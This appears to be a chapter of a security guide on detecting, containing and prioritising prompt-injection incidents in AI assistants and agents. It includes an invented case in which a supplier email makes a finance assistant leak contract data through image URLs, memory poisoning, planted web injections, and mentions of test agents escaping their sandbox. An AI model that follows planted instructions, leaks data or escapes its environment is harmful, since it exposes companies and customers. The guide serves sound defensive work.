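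## Detecting and containing an incident

Every defence can fail, so someone has to notice when one does. That person is usually a service desk employee who takes a complaint about an odd answer, or a SOC analyst who finds an unusual log entry. A single odd event rarely proves an attack, and an analyst can rule out the common harmless causes with a few quick checks.

### Signals and first checks

| Signal | Where it appears | Innocent explanation | Next check |
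|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens files unrelated to the question | Copilot's audit record; retrieval log | A vague question matched many files | Did the same answer draw on mail or a page from outside? |
| Image or link requests to a new domain | Proxy and DNS logs | A supplier's logo or a newsletter's tracking image | Does the address contain long, encoded text? Did it come from an answer? |
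| A new tool or MCP server | Configuration files; consent list | A developer is testing an approved connector | Ask the system's owner; compare it with the approval |
| An odd memory entry | Memory settings | The user asked the assistant to remember it | Ask the user; find out what the assistant read just before saving it |
| An agent signs in from a new place | Sign-in log | The supplier has moved to another data centre | Compare the address with the supplier's list; look for other uses of the token |
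| A burst of denied actions | Tool log; the target system's log | An expired token or a changed permission | Did the agent try one target repeatedly or many different ones? |
| A jump in spending | The model provider's usage page | Month-end work or a stuck agent | Which key, which hours and which addresses? |
| A user reports a strange answer | Service desk ticket | An ordinary model error | Save the chat before anyone deletes it |

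Staff should check requests to new domains first, because data may be leaving at that moment. Denied actions are easier to judge by their targets than by their number. An expired token usually causes the same refusal repeatedly, while an agent that tries 20 folders it has never used may be following someone else's instructions.

Finding hostile text doesn't prove that it had any effect. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes injections on live websites that used 22 techniques. One page advertised "military glasses" and contained hidden instructions for AI ad-review systems to approve the scam. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a real review system, so it graded attacks by what the attacker wanted. An analyst with their own company's logs has better evidence and can grade an event by what the assistant did after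 reading the text.

### Why familiar rules miss these events

Most SOC rules look for malware, stolen passwords or network intrusions. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that an AI incident may involve none of these. If a stranger gets a customer chatbot to reveal a customer's data, the network log shows an ordinary request and a 200 (success) status code.

In many attacks on AI office assistants, the employee's account is valid and has permission to open the files, so sign-in and access rules raise no alert. The malicious part is a few sentences of ordinary prose, so a virus scanner doesn't detect it.

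Tools that learn an account's normal behaviour have a related weakness. An agent may read hundreds of files a day and contact several services, so a theft can look much like its usual work, as in the Five Eyes example of the procurement agent.

The hostile text may also be missing from the log where a security analyst would look first. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a finance analyst receives an email with a link to a genuine news site. The link ends with a # sign followed by an instruction to summarise the article negatively. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the website, so it won't appear in the site's log or the company's proxy log, but the summarising tool puts the full address in its context window. The SOC would have to look in the original email or the tool's prompt log to find the instruction.

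### Writing and testing detection rules

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) includes example rules for a SIEM. One raises an alert when more than 50 content checks fail from one internet address within ten minutes. Another looks for answers that contain text formatted like a password or key. The guide gives no detection or false alarm rates, and Microsoft's 2026 playbook gives none for its own advice, so a team has to measure these rates itself.

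The 50-failure rule suits a public chatbot, where someone may type one attack after another. It would have missed EchoLeak, which needed only one email. It can also trigger falsely in an office where hundreds of employees share an IP address.

OWASP also suggests alerts that combine several signals. Willison's three-part test can be turned into such a rule: within ten minutes, the assistant opens outside content, opens a sensitive file, and causes a request to a domain that is new to the company. Suppose 500 employees make 10,000 requests a day. Of these, 10% open outside mail, 5% open a file labelled as sensitive, and 0.5% lead to a request to a new domain. A rule for new domains alone would raise 50 alerts a day. If the three events were independent, the combined rule would raise

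10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.25

alerts a day, or about one every four days. The true number will be higher, because finance and purchasing staff often open both outside mail and sensitive files. The rule also misses data that leaves from the vendor's servers, as it did in two of the ReLeak chains.

A rule that counts events needs a threshold. Suppose a company has 50 agents, and each has an average of two denied actions a day. If the denials are independent, the chance that one agent has at least k of them in a day is

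P(X ≥ k) = 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!)

| Denied actions that raise an alert | False alarms from 50 agents |
|---|---|
| 6 in a day | About six a week |
| 8 in a day | About one every 18 days |
| 10 in a day | About one every 14 months |

These figures are too optimistic because denials tend to come in groups. An agent with an expired token, for example, may retry every minute. Counting different targets instead of attempts removes much of this noise.

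Before switching a rule on, the team can run it on 30 days of old logs to see how many alerts it raises. The team can then stage a harmless event, such as a test email with instructions for the assistant to include an image from a domain the company owns.

Each rule should also have a label that other teams recognise. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. *AI Prompt Injection Response*, an open playbook for SOCs, uses the ATLAS code AML.T0051 for prompt injection. Analysts should take the codes from ATLAS itself, because other documents may number techniques differently. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) uses codes such as AT1070, which are not ATLAS codes.

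The Australian Signals Directorate recommends ATLAS but notes that it focuses on weaknesses in LLMs and may not cover every attack on agents. If no ATLAS code fits an attack, describing it in plain words is better than assigning a misleading code.

### The order of response

A company doesn't need a separate incident process for AI. Microsoft says most of the fundamentals of incident response still apply. The US standards agency NIST revised its general incident guidance in 2025, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, applies it to AI systems. The NIST guidance treats incident response as part of a company's risk management and organises the work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

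The analyst first needs a rough idea of severity. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests asking whether sensitive data left the company, whether the assistant changed anything, and whether the system is down, looping or running up costs. It also matters whether the incident is still going on and how much the agent can access. OWASP scores each kind of impact from 1 to 4 and uses the highest score for the whole incident. A payroll leak is therefore critical even if the assistant still works almost normally, whereas an average score could understate its severity.

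The steps below are in the usual order, with the reason for each.

1. Save the transcript, retrieved documents, tool calls, memory and configuration, and record the exact model version. The model may answer differently next time, so nobody can recreate this evidence later.
2. Cut the outbound routes by blocking the domain and turning off remote images and outgoing mail. This stops the loss without changing the agent's stored data.
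3. Pause the agent or connector, including scheduled runs and any code still running in a sandbox. An agent that loses its token in the middle of a task may leave a change half finished.
4. Revoke its tokens and keys after recording what each one allowed. A thief can use a stolen token even while the agent is paused.
5. Find the source text, starting with the documents the model received before the first strange action. The source shows where to search next.
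6. Search for other copies and for other people or agents that read them. Cleaning up too early would remove only the copies that someone happened to find.
7. Clean the memory and indexes, so that the text can't come back when the agent restarts.
8. Reverse the agent's actions, starting with the latest, and check each one in the system where it took place. The agent's own report may be incomplete.
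9. Notify the people affected and any authority that the law requires. Lawyers should start work on the first day, because a deadline may expire before the technical work is finished.
10. Restore the service in stages, beginning with functions that only read data.

AI Investigations (2026), a website with playbooks for investigators, recommends logging every action responders take, with the UTC time and the reason. It also recommends listing every account, credential and tool the agent had, because operators routinely underestimate how much they granted. Recording the model version is urgent too, because within weeks it may be impossible to establish which one was running.

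### When to hurry and when to wait

The order can change when money or data is still leaving. The table shows which actions can go ahead before the evidence is safe.

| Action | Evidence it may destroy | Should it wait for a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the bank to stop a payment | None | No, call immediately |
| Block a domain at the proxy | None | No |
| Pause scheduled runs | Usually none | No |
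| Revoke a token | The list of its permissions, on some platforms | Only long enough to take a screenshot |
| Shut down a sandbox | Running programs and temporary files | Yes, unless data is still leaving |
| Delete a chat, reset memory or rebuild an index | Often the only record of how the attack worked | Yes |

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment. This order matters for assistants with memory because the coalition's containment measures for them include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. Without copies, those steps could destroy the evidence that explains the incident.

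Repeating the question on the live system is also a mistake. It may send the data out a second time, and it adds new entries to the logs and memory. If the source is a web page, someone should save a copy from an isolated computer as soon as possible, because the attacker can change it.

Waiting for permission to shut down a system can do more harm than shutting it down by mistake. If an agent is copying four contracts a minute, it will copy another 120 during a 30-minute meeting about whether to pause it. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, an engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable, and legal staff advise. Reaching all of them at three in the morning could take an hour. The system's owner should therefore agree in advance that the analyst on duty may pause it without further approval.

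OWASP suggests a second communication channel outside the company's own systems. This matters more than usual if the suspect assistant can search mail or chat, because it could read the responders' discussion. The hostile text also shouldn't go into an ordinary ticket, where another assistant may process it. A restricted folder that no AI system indexes is safer.

### Cleaning memory and indexes

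Cleaning has to start at the source, because if an analyst deletes a hostile passage from the index but leaves the email in the mailbox, the next indexing run will put it back. The steps in the Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for poisoned retrieval systems are to remove the suspect item from the index, have a person review it, and then rebuild the index with new embeddings. For a single known email, deleting its passages may be enough. A full rebuild makes sense if the attacker could write directly to the vector store, since any passage might then be false.

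Searching for the attacker's exact words finds direct copies but misses text that a model has reworded. To look for reworded copies, an analyst can enter the hostile passage as a query in the retrieval pipeline and review the passages closest to it in meaning. Saved answers, shared agent notes and backups need checking too.

Memory is harder to clean because the agent usually writes the notes in its own words. The analyst should look for every entry saved during or after the suspect conversation, whatever it contains. If dated copies of the memory exist, it may be simpler to restore one from before the agent first read the hostile text. This also removes every useful note saved since then, which matters much more after six months than after a day.

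Checking only the victim's memory may not be enough. The Coalition for Secure AI describes MINJA, an attack in which someone with ordinary user access gets an agent to save false reasoning that later affects other users. In one test, a medical agent saved invented reasoning about a treatment together with a patient's number, then used that reasoning when it was later asked about that patient.

The agent retrieved this entry only for that patient, so an ordinary test question would not have revealed it. After cleaning a memory, the analyst should ask the agent about the suppliers, people or products named in the attack. The analyst should run this test in a new chat, with an agent that has no outbound access.

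### Reporting the incident

Reporting duties depend on the data, the country and the industry. The Coalition for Secure AI lists the EU's GDPR for personal data, NIS2 for critical infrastructure and DORA for financial companies, as well as separate breach laws in all 50 US states. Under the GDPR, a company must normally report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This rule applies whether a person or an AI agent disclosed the data.

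CISA (2025) also published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. It explains how the agency uses and protects that information. An opinion piece in CyberScoop praises the playbook's checklist, which runs from initial detection to technical analysis. A voluntary report doesn't replace one that the law requires. Before sharing prompts or transcripts, a company should remove personal data that the recipient doesn't need.

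### An invented case: a broken image in finance

In this invented case, a manufacturer has built a finance assistant on a rented model. The assistant searches supplier contracts and a shared mailbox, and displays its answers on a page that loads images. The company's proxy decrypts web traffic.

| Time | Event or response |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 08:50 | An email from a real supplier, Norrvik Packaging, reaches the shared mailbox. Its text includes an instruction to put contract details into an image address. |
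| 10:05 | A clerk asks for Norrvik's payment terms. The assistant opens the email and 14 contracts, and its answer contains a broken image. |
| 10:20 | The clerk reports the image. The service desk asks the clerk to leave the chat open and calls the SOC. |
| 10:26 | The analyst finds the 14 contracts in the retrieval log and an image request to an unknown domain in the proxy log. |
| 10:28 | The analyst starts exporting the transcript, logs, memory and configuration. |
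| 10:33 | Another employee's question retrieves the same email, and a second image request goes out. |
| 10:36 | The analyst blocks the domain and turns off images in the assistant. |
| 10:41 | The analyst pauses the assistant, as the head of finance has authorised in advance. |
| 10:55 | After recording their permissions, the analyst revokes the assistant's tokens. |
| 11:30 | Norrvik confirms by phone that someone has broken into one of its mailboxes. |
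| 13:00 | A search finds the email in two more mailboxes and three of its passages in the index. |
| 14:30 | The finance system's own log confirms that the assistant changed no records or payments. |
| 16:30 | The team has removed the emails and passages. It also finds and deletes a planted memory note. |

The analyst made one serious mistake by not blocking the domain at 10:27, before continuing the export. The block would have taken a minute, destroyed no evidence and prevented the second leak.

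The image addresses help limit the damage assessment. The first contains 1,900 characters of base64, in which every four characters carry three bytes, so it holds

1,900 × 3 ÷ 4 = 1,425 bytes

or roughly 240 words. Decoded, it gives the names, values and end dates of six contracts. The second repeats some of these and adds one more contract. The assistant opened at least 14 contracts, but only details of seven left in these requests. If the proxy had not decrypted traffic, the company would have had to assume that the attacker had the contents of every contract the assistant opened.

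The memory note is an instruction to include a supplier's logo in every answer about payments. It contains neither the attacker's domain nor any sentence from the email, so a text search for either misses it. The analyst finds it by its save time, 10:05.

### Attack, model error or user misuse

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) divides AI incidents into attacks on AI, misuse of AI or data, and AI failures. At 10:26 the analyst can't yet be sure which has happened, but the first containment steps are the same for all three.

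| Question | Attack | Model error | User misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the instruction come from? | Outside text or a changed tool | Nobody gave one | The user's own prompt |
| Who else is affected? | People whose assistant read the same text | People who gave it a similar task | Usually nobody |
| Where did the data go? | A destination that appears in the outside text | Usually nowhere, or to a wrong but familiar recipient | An address or account the user chose |

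The clerk asked only about Norrvik, so misuse is unlikely. A model might open irrelevant contracts by mistake, but it is unlikely to encode their details and send them to a domain named in an outsider's email by mistake. The evidence therefore points to an attack, even before Norrvik confirms the break-in.

If the evidence is less clear, the team can build an isolated copy of the assistant, with invented contracts and no network access, and run the same question 20 times with the suspect email and 20 times without it. If the assistant misbehaves in 12 runs, all with the email, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the email made no difference, all 12 would be runs with the email in only about one in 44,000 such tests. A single rerun would prove little. The test is also less informative if the provider has changed the model since the incident.

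An incident doesn't always fit one category. When OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, they escaped their test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). For Hugging Face, this was an intrusion, although it came from models pursuing their assigned task.

### Questions for the vendor and the return to service

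By Tuesday afternoon the company has also contacted the model provider and asks:

- Which exact model version answered at 10:05 and 10:33, and has it changed since?
- Did your own servers contact the domain or fetch any link from these conversations?
- Which records do you have from that day, when do they expire, and will you keep them until we have finished?
- Does any of the text remain in saved answers, memory or material for training?
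- Have other customers reported the same domain or similar text?
- When will we receive a written explanation of the cause and any fix?

The request to keep records is the most urgent, because the provider may delete them on a fixed schedule. OWASP advises asking the provider for a root cause analysis, the corrective measures and a timetable for further controls. In this case the main fault is in the company's own page, which loaded any image linked in the model's output. The provider can still help find out whether data left by another route.

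The leaked details include the names of contacts at two suppliers, so the lawyers count 72 hours from 10:26 on Tuesday and plan to report the breach by Thursday if it must be reported. The company also tells the seven suppliers whose contract details leaked.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a gradual restart with closer monitoring and management approval at key stages. On Wednesday afternoon, ten finance employees get the assistant back with new tokens, access to contracts only, and no images. The rest of the department follows on Friday. The assistant regains access to outside mail a week later, after the developers have added a program that removes links and images from every answer, and a test with a harmless email has confirmed that no image request gets through. Images stay off because nobody in finance misses them.

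## Deciding which risks to deal with first

The manufacturer in the invented case needed more than a week to bring one assistant safely back into service, and a company's inventory may list 30 systems, so a team with limited time has to choose where to start. Many teams follow the order of a published list of top risks, usually OWASP's. That list works well as a checklist, but its order is little help in deciding which of a company's own systems needs attention first.

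### OWASP's list for 2026

OWASP (2026) released the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Practitioners' votes alone decided the order of earlier editions. For this one, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, according to Respan (2026). ReversingLabs reports that OWASP built classifiers to sort the incidents and that 6,639 contained enough detail to use. OWASP did not use the other 1,075, about 14%, in the ranking.

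The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. OWASP chose this split so that a single year of imperfect data could not outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Text makes the model do something its operator did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches the wrong people or places, including logs |
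| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | The application can do more than its task needs, or acts without approval |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | A model, package or connector from outside is unsafe or not what it claims to be |
| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone plants harmful material in training data or in documents the model retrieves |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Requests use so much computing that the service slows down or the bill soars |
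| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong but convincing answer influences a person, a program or an agent |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Search by meaning returns text it shouldn't, or embeddings reveal their source |
| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | Other software displays or runs the model's output without checking it |

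A risk near the bottom of the OWASP list can still be serious. Improper Output Handling fell to last place, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that OWASP widened the entry to cover terminal control codes and pages that automatically load outside images. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both relied on such images. A company whose own assistant automatically loads outside images should probably deal with this risk before most of those ranked above it.

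The code numbers have changed too. "LLM06" meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and now means Unbounded Consumption, so a supplier's questionnaire or a test report needs the year next to each code.

OWASP has a separate list for agents, first published on 9 December 2025. It covers models that use tools and memory to take actions that affect other systems, while the LLM list covers models that work as one component of an application. The agent list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The HR assistant that answers from documents falls mainly under the LLM list, while the invoice agent needs both. The new LLM edition has 122 pages, up from 46, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, so a small team may prefer to read only the entries that match its systems.

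### Where votes and incidents disagree

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten if risks had been ranked by incident count alone. Misinformation had one of the highest incident counts but ranked near the bottom of the vote.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the vote matters. Suppose OWASP had averaged the two rankings, with three-quarters of the weight on the vote. Prompt injection, first by vote and at best eleventh by incidents, would get

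(0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 11) = 3.5

If sensitive information disclosure was second in both rankings, its average rank would be 2, which would put it first. OWASP must therefore have used something other than an average of ranks, perhaps scores that reflect how far ahead an entry was in the vote. Prompt injection's number one position is a sign that practitioners are very worried about it, but not a measure of how often it causes a loss.

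The incident count also has problems, because a vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. A flaw in Copilot and a flaw in a hobby project may each count as one record. Another public collection, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, lists as incidents published flaws, researchers' demonstrations and even each attack type in a testing tool. OWASP's data may be more selective, but according to Claw Times, its round-up of eight incidents from early 2026 includes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used Claude as a tool. Securing a company's own assistants would not prevent that kind of attack.

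Misinformation probably scores high partly because wrong answers are easy to notice and need no attacker. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave wrong information about a refund. Invicti describes a case closer to a SOC's work, in which an assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Security teams tend to treat such errors as somebody else's quality problem, which may explain the low vote.

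### Do good defences explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This is plausible, since newer models resist most known attacks and blocked attempts rarely enter public records. But other causes would produce the same low count.

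| Explanation | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attempts | Recent models do well against known attacks | Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, which still rank high on incidents |
| Victims don't notice | EchoLeak's email told Copilot not to mention it; some ReLeak data left from Microsoft's servers | These were researchers' demonstrations, with no known victims |
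| Victims don't report | A company has little reason to publicise a leak unless the law requires it | This applies to other kinds of leak too |
| Few criminals try | Web scans have found mostly crude attempts | The scans don't cover email or private documents |
| Incidents are filed under another entry | EchoLeak was also a data leak and an output-handling fault | The effect depends on how OWASP's classifiers treated such cases |

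A team can test the first explanation by checking its mail filter's quarantine and its assistant's injection flags, which should contain serious attacks if defences are stopping many of them. If an analyst reads 50 flagged messages and finds only newsletters and security articles, that is some evidence that few attackers are trying, or that the filter misses the more skilled attacks. Sending a harmless test email helps to show which is true.

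Scans of the public web offer another test, because they find planted instructions before any company's defences can block them.

### What researchers found on live websites

Google's researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They first looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI", then had Gemini judge the purpose of each suspicious passage, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often from articles about prompt injection.

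The real injections included pranks, requests to recommend a particular business, and attempts to keep AI agents away from a site. One led agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer, but these were mostly crude and looked like experiments. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

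Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Three months is too short to establish a trend, but if that rate continued for a year, the number would triple (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). The total is also unclear from the percentage, since a rise from 100 pages to 132 and one from 10,000 to 13,200 are both 32%. Some of the increase could come from differences in the size of the monthly archives, if Google did not correct for them.

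This method searches for familiar phrases, so it finds crude attacks more easily. It would probably have missed EchoLeak's email, which never mentioned AI. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private mail. Google's measurements ended in February 2026, before the current agents came out, and it expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated.

The security firm Forcepoint found attempts with a clearer financial motive. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for AI agents that can spend money. Another page tried to direct payments to a donation link. Several domains used the same templates, which Forcepoint takes as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Unit 42's examples from live websites, such as the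 page aimed at ad-review systems, are consistent with these findings.

Given these findings, a shortage of capable attackers likely explains part of the low count, at least until early 2026, and good defences probably explain another part. The difference matters for planning because defences should hold the count down as long as they keep up, but the shortage of attackers could end quickly once more agents can make payments.

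Companies have suffered confirmed harm through simpler routes than prompt injection, as in the Drift and Mittwald breaches, the chat-stealing browser extensions and the deletion of a database on Replit. These selected cases don't show which route is most common, but they are a good reason to check tokens, extensions and write permissions before buying an injection filter.

### Three systems, ranked

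A company can rank its own systems with the information in its inventory. The method below scores each system on four points.

| Score | Outside text read (T) | Data reachable (D) | Outbound routes (O) | Hardest action to reverse (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Public information only | None | Not used |
| 1 | Only text from trusted staff | One team's routine records | Fixed, approved destinations | Answers and drafts |
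| 2 | Text from known outsiders, such as suppliers | One employee's mail and files, or customers' records | Links, images or web searches | Changes that staff can undo with some effort |
| 3 | Text from anyone | Company-wide data or administrators' keys | Any address, or answers shown to strangers | Changes that can destroy data or stop a service |

The priority is

T × (D × O + 3 × R)

The formula multiplies data by outbound routes because an attacker can't steal data that has no way out, as in Willison's test. The formula triples R so that damage and theft can each contribute up to 9 points. T starts at 1 because an agent can also fail without an attacker.

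Suppose a company has three systems. A chatbot on its public website answers questions using published product pages. An office copilot reads employees' mail and files. A server agent restarts and reconfigures servers when IT staff ask it to, and can download updates only from approved addresses.

| System | T | D | O | R | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office copilot | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 × (4 + 3) = 21 |
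| Server agent | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 × (3 + 9) = 12 |
| Public chatbot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 × (0 + 3) = 9 |

The chatbot gets the highest score for outbound routes because its answers go straight to strangers, who may include the attacker. This does little harm while the chatbot can access only public information. The server agent could do the most damage of the three, but outsiders have no obvious way to give it instructions.

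Now someone lets the server agent read the customer support queue so it can connect complaints with server faults. Anyone can write to the queue, so this read-only permission is riskier than it looks. The agent's score for outside text rises from 1 to 3, which raises its priority from 12 to 36 and puts it first. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes an OWASP example of the same pattern, in which text planted in a support ticket or feedback form makes a user's assistant act with the user's higher access.

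If the chatbot gains the ability to look up any customer's order, its data score rises to 2 and its priority to 3 × (6 + 3) = 27, which also puts it ahead of the copilot. Together, the two changes move the copilot from first to last, even though the copilot itself stays the same.

A team should also consider how long each fix takes. Removing the support queue from the server agent might take ten minutes and would lower its priority score by 24 points. Restricting the chatbot to the signed-in customer's own orders might take a developer two days and would return its score to 9, because visitors could then extract only their own data. The ten-minute fix should come first even if the scores were swapped.

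The scores are rough judgements, so a risk scored 36 isn't necessarily three times as dangerous as one scored 12. It helps to check whether a small change in one score would alter the order. In this example, giving more or less weight to R doesn't change the order, but changing the server agent's score for outside text from 1 to 2 would make its priority 24 and put it first. The team should therefore find out whether the agent reads monitoring alerts, since these can contain text from outsiders, such as a visitor's browser name.

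Staff should repair a known vulnerability without waiting to score its risk. For example, an unpatched Langflow server that anyone on the internet can reach goes to the top of the list.

Some practitioners object to putting so much weight on what an agent is allowed to do. In ReversingLabs' article, Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues that an agent with fewer powers is also less able to find and close its own security gaps. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and learning from them. That works when a server fails to restart, because staff notice and try again, but it can't bring back a customer list that has already left the company. The server agent can keep most of its powers if it can't read text from strangers.

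### This week, this quarter and before the next deployment

Five tasks are worth doing this week, in this order. In a medium-sized company, they will probably take two people a few days.

1. Find AI servers that the internet can reach without a sign-in, and update or disconnect them. If one was exposed while it had a serious flaw, investigate it as well.
2. List every agent that can change something, and write down who can send it text. The OAuth consent list and the automation platform's admin centre will show most of them.
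3. Where strangers can send text to such an agent, remove that source or make the agent's changes wait for approval.
4. Put a tested spending cap on every model key.
5. Authorise the analyst on duty to pause each agent, and try the off switch of the most powerful one.

The team can spend the rest of the quarter on the slower work: scoring the remaining systems, starting to correct permissions on HR, finance and legal sites, and running the two-account test on each retrieval assistant. Agents that run under an employee's account should get their own accounts. Log retention needs attention early in the quarter, because the team can't recover expired records.

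Limiting use also takes more than a monthly cap. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into hundreds of operations. He recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, and an automatic stop for abnormal use. For the invoice agent, a step limit and a daily cap may be enough.

Somebody should also take responsibility for wrong answers, because they cause many incidents. For the public chatbot, an employee who knows the products could check 20 answers a month about prices, refunds and guarantees. The check takes about an hour and shows which pages the chatbot misreads.

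Before the next deployment, the project team can use the OWASP list as a checklist. Respan suggests naming the feature that makes each of the ten risks possible, such as the document store for vector weaknesses. If a risk has no matching feature, it may not apply, or the team may have forgotten part of the system. The team should mark anything it couldn't test as "not tested" in the results, because readers could mistake a blank for a pass.

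*The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) summarises four controls that Steve Wilson, who co-leads the OWASP list, recommends: read-only tools in place of general connectors, requests that run under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Wilson works for Exabeam, a security company, but a team can apply most of this advice with software it already has.

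Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software sold in the EU, including software with an AI feature, to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Manufacturers should have the contact details and a draft of the form ready before the product goes on sale.

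After launch, any request to give a system new data, a new source of text or a new tool should include the system's recalculated score. The person asked to connect the server agent to the support queue would then have seen, before approving the request, that it would raise the score from 12 to 36.
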